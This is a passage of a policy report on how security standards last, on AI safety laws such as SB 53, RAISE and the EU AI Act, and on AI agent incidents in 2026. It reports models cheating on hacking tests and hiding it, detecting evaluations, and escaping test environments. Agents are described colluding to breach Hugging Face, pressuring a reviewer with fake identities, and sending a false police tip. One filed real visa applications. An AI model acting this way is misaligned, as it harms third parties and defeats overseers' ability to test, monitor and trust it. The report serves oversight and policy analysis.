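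The move to post-quantum encryption is a newer case and a fairer test of the factors, because it wasn't used to choose them. Governments want websites to adopt this encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the plans of seven countries and the European Union with what servers did in *Mind the Gap*. They tested a million domains from 11 places around the world in July 2025, November 2025 and March 2026, making more than two billion connections.

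National deadlines and priority sectors had little to do with the adoption of post-quantum cryptography. Cloudflare and Fastly, two companies that deliver web pages for others, accounted for nearly 70% of it, and their default settings had more effect than official advice. Servers converged on a single design, which combines an older method with a medium-strength post-quantum one. Australia and the United States allow such combinations but do not recommend them, and both prefer a stronger version of the post-quantum part.

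This supports the view that having a few capable companies with ready-made tools matters more than having a named owner and a deadline. But the mandates may still have an effect, since most official deadlines fall between 2030 and 2035 and organisations often wait until the last month to act.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

Fifteen standards are too few for statistical analysis. There are 27 possible combinations of scores for tooling, owner and enforcement, and the 15 standards cover only ten of them. If one more standard with good tools had failed, tooling would look much less important. The standards also aren't independent of each other, since three come from the same presidential order and three concern DNS security.

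The cases are also unusually well documented. Standards that failed quietly leave few measurements, so the real failure rate is probably higher than in the table. Most of the cases are American, and state enforcement might have a stronger effect in countries where regulators have more power over companies.

Hindsight is the hardest problem to fix. For example, it is difficult to score the attestation form's enforcement as of 2022 while knowing that the government later abandoned it. The extra questions about benefits, outages and users of the output have even weaker support, because they came from looking at the cases that the first three factors did not explain, and only new cases can test them.

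### Standards that last without reducing harm

A standard can last without achieving its purpose. Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and organisations, studied how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination without clearly defining it. *Organizations and Law* (Talking About Organizations, 2024) summarises her finding that when a law is ambiguous, regulates procedures and is weakly enforced, employers must decide for themselves what compliance means. Many employers set up offices and grievance procedures, whether or not these reduced discrimination. Some courts then accepted the procedures as evidence of compliance, which gave other employers a reason to copy them.

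The attestation form met all three of Edelman's conditions. It required "good-faith" efforts, covered the supplier's procedures and had little enforcement behind it. Her theory explains well why the form became paperwork, but not why it ended so soon, since a form that is easy to complete and protects its signers should be popular with them. PCI DSS is closer to the employers' grievance procedures. An annual certificate has commercial value to a merchant even if the merchant's controls lapse a month later, and the assessors who sell certificates want the system to continue.

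But vague rules don't always lead to empty compliance. The 2022 pipeline rules were less specific than the 2021 list and worked better, probably because TSA had to approve each plan. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, argues that managers don't always do harm when they reinterpret a law in their own terms. The SEC's disclosure rule may be an example, since it made boards take more interest in security even though companies struggled to interpret the word "material".

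A company can also follow a security standard in good faith and get little protection from it. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies that compared organisations' security measures with outcomes such as break-ins and insurance claims. Reducing the number of systems that outsiders can reach ranked first for effectiveness, followed by installing updates quickly.

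The evidence for multi-factor login is mixed. A Microsoft study found that it made account takeovers 99% less likely. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared 11 security measures across whole organisations, multi-factor login was the least strongly associated with fewer claims. One explanation is that organisations apply it unevenly, so an intruder can look for an account without it, as happened at Colonial Pipeline. Another is that Marsh's clients face more skilled attackers.

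Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation uses a security measure matters more than whether it has one, so mandates for specific measures are unlikely to reduce risk. They prefer policies that help organisations carry out security measures, such as CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The evidence does not quite justify so broad a conclusion. Most of the studies found correlations, and companies with better security teams probably do many things well. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure from outside an organisation. The rankings may also be unstable, since a newer Marsh study, reported in Risk Academy's *Incident response, MFA, and EDR rank as top controls*, puts multi-factor authentication near the top.

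Chip cards are the clearest exception to their conclusion. The liability shift pushed shops towards one specific measure, and counterfeit fraud fell sharply where they adopted it. A chip terminal works much the same way in every shop, whereas two companies can both claim to have multi-factor login and mean different things. Mandating a specific measure probably works best when the measure is hard to implement badly.

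### Political support as a rival explanation

A sceptic could say that whether a standard survives depends on what powerful people want rather than on its design. Anderson and Baqer argue in *Reconciling Multiple Objectives* that security protocols determine who can do what in a system, so the fight over which one to adopt is political as well as economic. The Internet Governance Project's *do not complicate routing security with voodoo economics* (2011) similarly criticised research on signed names and routes for paying too much attention to operators' incentives and too little to who would control whom.

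The American cases partly support this view. The Biden administration created the attestation mandate, and the Trump administration cancelled the plan to check the forms and then the mandate itself. Scores for tooling or ownership could not have predicted the result of the 2024 election. If CISA had published the form in 2022, the checks might have been running before the change of president.

But the same administration kept Biden's plan for endpoint monitoring data, and it replaced his logging rules when it rescinded them. It also renewed the pipeline orders, although seven trade associations had attacked the original version in a letter. Software companies criticised attestation less harshly, and SAFECode defended it. If organised opposition decided which rules survive, the pipeline orders should have been the first to be rescinded. They may have had more support than the letter suggests,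 since millions of voters remembered the petrol shortage.

Politics also affects the enforcement scores. Google and the card networks had the power to impose their rules, but no government or company had comparable power over the world's domain names. The sceptic is partly right, because reliable enforcement depends on someone having the power to impose it.

When a standard depends on governments, its design seems to influence how many defenders it has when its sponsors leave office. Agencies had their own reasons to keep endpoint monitoring. They would also have had a reason to defend attestation forms if they had used them to reject unsafe software, but there is no public record of any agency doing so.

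## What AI developers had to test and document by mid-2026

AI developers were testing their models and publishing some of the results for years before any law required it. California made several of these practices mandatory in January 2026. New York and Illinois passed similar laws that take effect in 2027, and the European Union has its own rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Large developers therefore already had a lot of documentation on how they looked for dangers when the incidents of 2026 became public.

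### Tests, cards and frameworks

In an evaluation, a tester gives a model a task, such as breaking into a dummy computer network, and some tools to do it with. The model usually tries many times, because its results can vary, and a program, a person or another model grades the attempts. The results are a percentage score and transcripts of what the model wrote and did. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, and others measure what it tends to do, such as whether it cheats when it has the chance.

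Developers publish selected results in a system card. The format grew out of the model card, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and other researchers, mostly at Google, proposed in 2018. They intended it to be a page or two on what a model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. System cards for leading models can now be more than a hundred pages long.

The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, shows how detailed this documentation can be. Anthropic ran automated audits of the model and used tools that read its internal activity to see whether it suspected it was being tested. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that this suspicion had affected something the model chose to do. 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure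 the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Readers need that estimate to know how far to trust the card's other results. However, outsiders could raise this objection only because Anthropic had published the 43% figure.

Some developers also publish separate risk reports. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on an earlier model called Mythos Preview, covers how the model could cause harm, how the company monitored the model's training, and abilities that could make bad behaviour hard to catch, such as keeping secrets.

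A safety framework sets out commitments that a developer makes in advance for all its models. For example, the developer might commit that if a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, it will not release the model until it has blocked such requests and tightened its security. Anthropic published its first framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Each developer writes its own framework, runs most of the tests and decides whether the results trigger those commitments.

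### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have four main duties:

1. Publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days.
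2. Publish a report on each new model by the day of its release. The report summarises the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played. A system card can serve as this report.
3. Send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using its models inside the company. The default is every three months, but the developer can set another reasonable schedule.
4. Report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

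Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents too, but their model reports need only basic facts such as intended uses and supported languages.

California law requires the framework to explain how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, but it sets no minimum standard for that definition. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a vague promise is less risky for the developer than a precise one. Pipeline operators also wrote their own plans after 2022, but TSA had to approve each one, whereas no California official has to approve a safety framework.

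The definition of an incident is also narrow. If thieves copy a frontier model, the theft counts only if it leads to death or injury. One category doesn't require anyone to be hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could therefore argue over whether OpenAI had to report its agents' 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

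*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, explains that companies design the precautions and disclose the evidence because they know the most about their models, while the government checks their claims. The law is much stronger on the companies' role than on the government's. California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but nobody has to read a system card before a release, and the law gives no official the power to order an outside test. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers dropped that requirement and narrowed some kinds of incident to cases where harm actually occurs.

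Large developers also may not make materially false statements about how they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, that is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's law. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework, while all frontier developers must publish model reports and report incidents within 72 hours. As in California, the incident reports are exempt from public records law. Sidhu and colleagues point out that New York also adopted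 California's definition of an incident, so developers will have only one definition to apply, though they will still have two deadlines to meet.

New York has been building its enforcement of the RAISE Act from almost nothing. Its new oversight office, DIGIT, made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the attorney general set up a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

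Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the law as built, like the other two state laws, around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. From 2028, SB 315 will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which no other state had required, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

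The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Signatories write a safety framework and a report on each model, much as they do in California, but they send these documents to the European Commission's AI Office and need not publish them in full.

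| | California | New York | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Must publish | Framework and a report on each model | Framework and a report on each model | Summary of training data |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
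| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European fines and their start date come from the act as the EU adopted it in 2024. For any company with annual revenue above $500 million, a fine of 3% of that revenue would be at least 15 times California's maximum.

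Separate European rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Lawmakers have deferred most of these requirements to December 2, 2027, for a list of sensitive uses, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives those dates but lists August 2, 2026, as the start of incident reporting for high-risk systems. On paper, providers had to report failures more than a year before they had to meet the main requirements for preventing them.

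### How complete the documents are

Scores on the best-known measure of openness fell in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclosed the sources of their training data and how they tested for risks. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

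The drop exaggerates how much companies retreated. The researchers had changed many of the indicators, and they scored several secretive companies for the first time. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, and companies that prepared their own reports tended to score higher. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

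Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published their evaluation results but too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the evaluations. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers couldn't rule out that a model had been trained on the test questions.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) rated xAI much higher. It used language models to grade the documentation of 50 models, for less than $3 in total, and put xAI near the top with about 80%, alongside Anthropic and Microsoft. The two projects measured different things, since the Atlas gave the most weight to safety information and many of the index's questions were about data and computing power. Even so, scores of 14 and 80 for the same company suggest that people don't agree on what complete documentation looks like. The Atlas also found 947 different section names in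 the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, including 97 for information about how to use a model.

The same problem affects the AI version of the software bill of materials. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 97,500 of these lists, which software had generated from models on Hugging Face. The fields that the format requires were consistently there. The weakest part was the information that should come from model cards, and entries on intended use, limitations and safety risks were often missing. A program can fill in a model's name, but somebody has to sit down and write what the model is bad at. (Very few of these models are large enough for SB 53 to apply.)

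All three studies checked whether information was present, but not whether it was true. The index and the Atlas came out before SB 53 took effect, so they can't show whether the law has improved anything.

### Late cards and early enforcement

Before 2026, a developer could publish a model card late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a new frontier model without publishing a report risks a fine.

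There seems to be no public record of such a fine. Outsiders also can't tell how many incidents developers have reported, because the reports are confidential and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, as Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) reported. He had subpoenaed the company in September as part of an investigation that includes the Hugging Face breach, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Some of the accusations are about deceptive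 safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), and could make companies more careful about what they write in a card. But public nuisance is a much older legal idea than SB 53, and the state could win on it without showing that the new documentation duties work.

### Why AI tests are hard to standardise

AI evaluations are much less dependable than the checks made by card terminals and browsers. A terminal either gets the right code from a chip or it doesn't, and a browser that checks the same timestamp twice gets the same answer. Designing an AI test that is still meaningful a year later is harder than running one, and a lack of software is not the main problem. Anyone can run evaluations with Inspect, a free toolkit from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. AISI released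 more of its own code in June 2026.

Tests become less informative as models improve. AISI estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. It later shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, equivalent to an almost sixfold rise in a year. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did so well that the test suite was too easy to measure their limits. Such results show only the minimum a model can do.

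The result also depends on details of the set-up that a card may not mention. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with an extra line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, a developer could honestly publish either 34% or 7% for the same model on nearly the same test.

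Models also cheat on tests of ability, which can make them look more capable than they are. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tried five leading models on hacking tasks and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its counts as minimum figures because its monitoring may have missed some attempts. AISI had set up one test wrongly, making it impossible to solve, and the model tried to get into AISI's own systems from an outside service. Readers could not learn any of this from a percentage in a card unless somebody had read the transcripts.

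The hardest problem may be that models often suspect they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions. A tester who relied on the model's statements would have missed most of the cases in which it recognized a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives a figure for Mythos Preview, and 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's work, gives one for Mythos 5.2.

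| Model | What the tester counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The model correctly identified an evaluation | 80% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The model privately considered that it might be in a test | About 29% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (AISI) | The model considered whether it was in an evaluation | 96% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | The suspicion affected a choice | 43% |

These numbers do not form a trend, because the testers counted different things in different situations. The two figures for Mythos 5.2 show how much the result can depend on the definition and the choice of test. The problem is not limited to one company. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that test awareness in Chinese models had risen within months from almost nothing to near the American level.

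Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for AI companies, argues that this awareness makes evaluations less reliable as evidence, since a model could behave well in the test and differently afterwards. But a model that suspects it is being tested may still behave the same way when it thinks no one is watching, as Anthropic says it wants Claude to do. The useful measurement is how much behaviour differs between the two situations, which peralice's experiment estimated crudely and which cheema wants Anthropic to publish.

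Monitoring models after release could catch some of what tests miss, and the Institute for Security and Technology would make it the main form of control. But monitoring is getting harder too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from December, found that several properties that let a monitor follow what a model is doing were weakening.

### Scoring the AI rules

SB 53 gets a "partly" for tooling because free software can run the tests, but people still have to design them, read the transcripts and write the card. It gets a "yes" for owner because the law names the developer and holds it responsible for failures. It gets a "partly" for enforcement because the law includes a penalty, but the state hasn't yet shown that it will reliably impose it. RAISE and the European rules for general-purpose models get the same scores, and Illinois probably does too, though three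 of the four sets of rules are too new for a firm judgement on enforcement. Developers had the same tools for the earlier voluntary cards and frameworks, but nobody was required to produce them, and companies that didn't faced no consequences.

PCI DSS and supplier attestation scored the same, but only PCI DSS, whose results somebody used, has lasted. In California, officials have to review incident reports, but no buyer or official has to use a system card in a decision. Starting in 2028, auditors in Illinois will need developers' test records. If developers choose and pay those auditors, they could face the same conflict of interest as PCI assessors.

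## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the first responses

The rules in force by mid-2026 mainly covered models that a developer was about to release. The incidents that became public from July onwards happened mostly during tests, and the most serious one mainly involved a model that OpenAI never intended to release. All of them involved AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as a web browser and take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one.

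### What the agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking, and was running the models as agents in what it thought was an isolated environment. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later investigated. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated in a way OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

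Hugging Face called the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the immediate harm was limited, but similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more.

Later that month, AISI, the British government's testing body, had its own incident while running hacking exercises with seven models. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's reviewer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that it had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

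On October 9, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions during tests. One had sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Another was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, and the model used the real form on a State Department website. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them.

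Some agents had been active on the internet well before July. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) traces such activity back to at least March 6. It also documents attempts to hack three public data providers, including an Australian government website, and links at least some of the activity to groups of OpenAI agents.

### How long detection took

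| Incident | When it happened | When somebody detected it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 9–13 | By July 16 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
| AISI's hacking tests | July 25–28 | July 28 | August 4 |
| Anthropic's false police tip | July 18 | Late September | October 9 |
| Attempted hacks of three data providers | May 25 to June 21 | By September 23 | September 23, from outside researchers |

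AISI stopped its tests within about an hour of the alert, but by then the agents had been acting outside their limits for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching this kind of test as it ran.

The false homicide tip to Philadelphia police took more than two months to detect. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police had treated the tip as spam and not passed it on to investigators, but they still called the delay "unacceptable".

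A stricter reporting deadline would have done little to shorten that delay, while better monitoring would have done far more. California's 15-day deadline, for example, starts when the developer discovers an incident, and Anthropic seems to have told the police within about two weeks of discovering this one.

OpenAI already had better monitoring but left it off during the test to measure what the models could do without restrictions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Unlike the federal agencies that struggled with logging after SolarWinds, OpenAI had working software.

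### What the reporting laws missed

California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for the AI governance think tank GovAI. The state's definition covers most kinds of incident only if somebody is hurt. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but European rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

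The duty to publish a report on each model has a similar gap, because it applies only when a developer releases the model. OpenAI described the main model behind the breach as an internal research prototype and has since deactivated it, so a public report may never have been due. California receives summaries of the risks from internal use, but outsiders can't read them.

Kara points out that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from outside researchers, companies that agents had attacked, government testers and voluntary disclosures by AI firms. Reporting laws contributed little, though several jurisdictions already had them. An outsider also exposed the DigiNotar breach.

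### What the testers changed

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. On October 1, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three changes and could resume most testing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped with the work.

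Meeting the first condition partly meant using controls that AISI already had. AISI limited internet access in its other tests but left it open in these so that the agents would have the same resources as a human attacker. AISI admits that it did not reconsider this choice quickly enough as models improved.

The review of test design addressed runs in which a mistake in the instructions made the task appear to have no solution within the agent's limits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses difficult tasks "without a safe exit" in its analysis of the breach. Testers can check with fairly little effort that every task has a legitimate solution. This check would not be enough by itself, since some of AISI's agents overstepped their limits even when their instructions were correct.

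Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour. This is easy, but it makes some tests less informative. A model that can't download tools or look things up may do worse in a hacking test than it would when used by a real criminal, so the developer may underestimate the danger.

In July, OpenAI put strict controls on its research systems and accepted that they would slow its work. Its August plan added limits on what research systems can reach, regular security testing, monitoring of the reasoning models write as they work, and a process for handling incidents through a central team.

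All three organisations wrote their own conditions and decided for themselves whether they had met them. AISI can't impose its conditions on anyone else. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to help develop shared practices that could later become formal standards, and is not trying to make them compulsory.

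### The ten federal practices

On October 16, about three months after the Hugging Face breach, three American agencies jointly published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The agencies were the standards agency NIST, the cyber defence agency CISA, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and helps protect government networks. The practices are voluntary and are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

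| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls. 2. Trained staff and a plan |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity. 4. Testing and protecting the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Keeping and analysing evidence. 6. Stopping the activity |
| Recover | 7. Checking containment before agents start again |
| Report | 8. Working with the people affected. 9. Telling the government. 10. Informing the public |

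Much of the detail is ordinary computer security, and the document links many of its steps to NIST's existing cybersecurity framework. For example, it advises organisations to limit agents to an approved list of sites where possible, and to have a way to stop them quickly. It also advises them to expect that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes, which OpenAI's isolated environment failed to withstand. This reliance on existing practice helps explain why the agencies could publish so soon, and it fits Kingdon's view that officials use solutions they already have.

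The document's definitions are newer. It calls advanced AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term, and defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's explicit or implied limits. An incident counts even if it affects no one outside the organisation. An event doesn't count if a criminal tricked the agent into misbehaving, because the agent was following instructions. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

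This covers much more than California's definition. The Hugging Face breach clearly qualifies, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident too. The false police tip is harder to classify. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The tip broke an implied limit at most, and a company could argue that one spam message was not "significant".

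Human mistakes can also make it hard to tell whether an AI agent was instructed to do something. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a hacking test in which engineers invented a company name that turned out to match a real web domain. The instructions named the company and gave addresses inside the simulation, but in a handful of runs the models tried to get into the real domain, which Irregular says it did not instruct them to do.

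Even the agencies describe a control incident in two ways. NSA's October 20 press release refers to actions "with real-world impacts", while the guidance includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company. A company that relied on the press release might leave out contained failures that could warn others. The guidance also leaves severity scoring largely to future work. Until the agencies settle on a common scale, one developer could rate an incident as minor when another would rate it as serious.

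Australia published similar advice on November 12. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate's cybersecurity website, recommends limited permissions, passwords and keys that expire quickly, and emergency shutdown procedures that the tester has tried. It warns testers against relying only on written instructions or a model's built-in safeguards, an approach that failed in the police tip case.

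### The White House demand for disclosure

The White House at first favoured voluntary measures. In early August it completed a voluntary framework for testing how well American models can hack (Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). On September 29 it announced an executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The White House also launched a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out the accord alongside six developers.

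The visa applications led to a firmer tone within two weeks. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the applications prompted the task force's first "action". The task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

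The demand for immediate reporting came before there was a process for it. The task force formally adopted its charter around the time of its first meeting in mid-October (Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*). At that meeting it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for developers to report incidents. Even TSA's rushed pipeline orders of 2021 set a deadline and named CISA as the recipient. A demand to report "immediately" is hard to obey or enforce unless developers know which incidents to report, when the reporting period starts and whom to notify.

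The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such bodies have a mixed record in computer security. Certificate authorities have reason to follow the CA/Browser Forum's rules because browser makers can refuse certificates from those that break them. The payment card council leaves enforcement to the card networks, and many merchants let their controls lapse between audits. An AI industry body would need some member or government that could withhold something a careless developer wanted.

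### Investigators inside the companies

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach was limited in scope. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, June 26 to July 13. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation, or its planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact information. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions.

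METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to run experiments. Payment card assessors have a more direct financial reason to be lenient, because the merchants they assess hire them.

The investigation still produced information that OpenAI had not. In July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to get the solutions to the test, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. Mowshowitz (2026), a critic of the company, complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's own report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning, while METR's quotes it. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice, the second time to give them more transcripts after they had pointed out gaps in the data. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which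 also could not compel answers, got Microsoft to correct its account through similar persistence.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outsiders longer access. On October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Each organisation has an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

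Anthropic compared the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Bank examiners work for regulators that can penalise the bank, but METR can only publish what it finds. No law seems to stop either company from ending the arrangement. Still, embedded staff could notice a problem that no incident report mentions, and they can ask questions before a breach occurs.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

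Kara's brief for GovAI recommends seven changes to the state and European reporting rules:

1. Developers should report near-misses as well as incidents.
2. The rules should cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Independent investigators should examine serious incidents and near-misses.
4. Rules should require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its operator.
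5. Rules should specify which data developers must keep.
6. Governments should test "safe harbours", which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
7. Developers should plan how to fix failures, and somebody should check that they do it and pass the lessons on to the industry.

The second recommendation deals with what the 2026 incidents had in common. The fourth would have helped Hugging Face, which called the police because it could not tell whose agents had broken in. METR's experience supports the fifth, since its report became more useful when OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts.

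The first is the riskiest, because near-misses could be very common. One test at OpenAI involved more than a thousand agents that broke their limits. A cautious lawyer might also report every small deviation, much as companies over-reported under the SEC's disclosure rule. Analysts can learn a lot from near-misses only if developers can rank them by severity and the agency has enough staff to read the reports. CISA, one of the recipients under the federal guidance, was already understaffed.

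The sixth recommendation addresses a conflict that Hoefer also describes. A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, but a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same facts. OpenAI published its technical report in August, and California's attorney general subpoenaed the company in September and sued it in November. Even if the report did not cause the lawsuit, other developers' lawyers may advise them to write less in their own reports.

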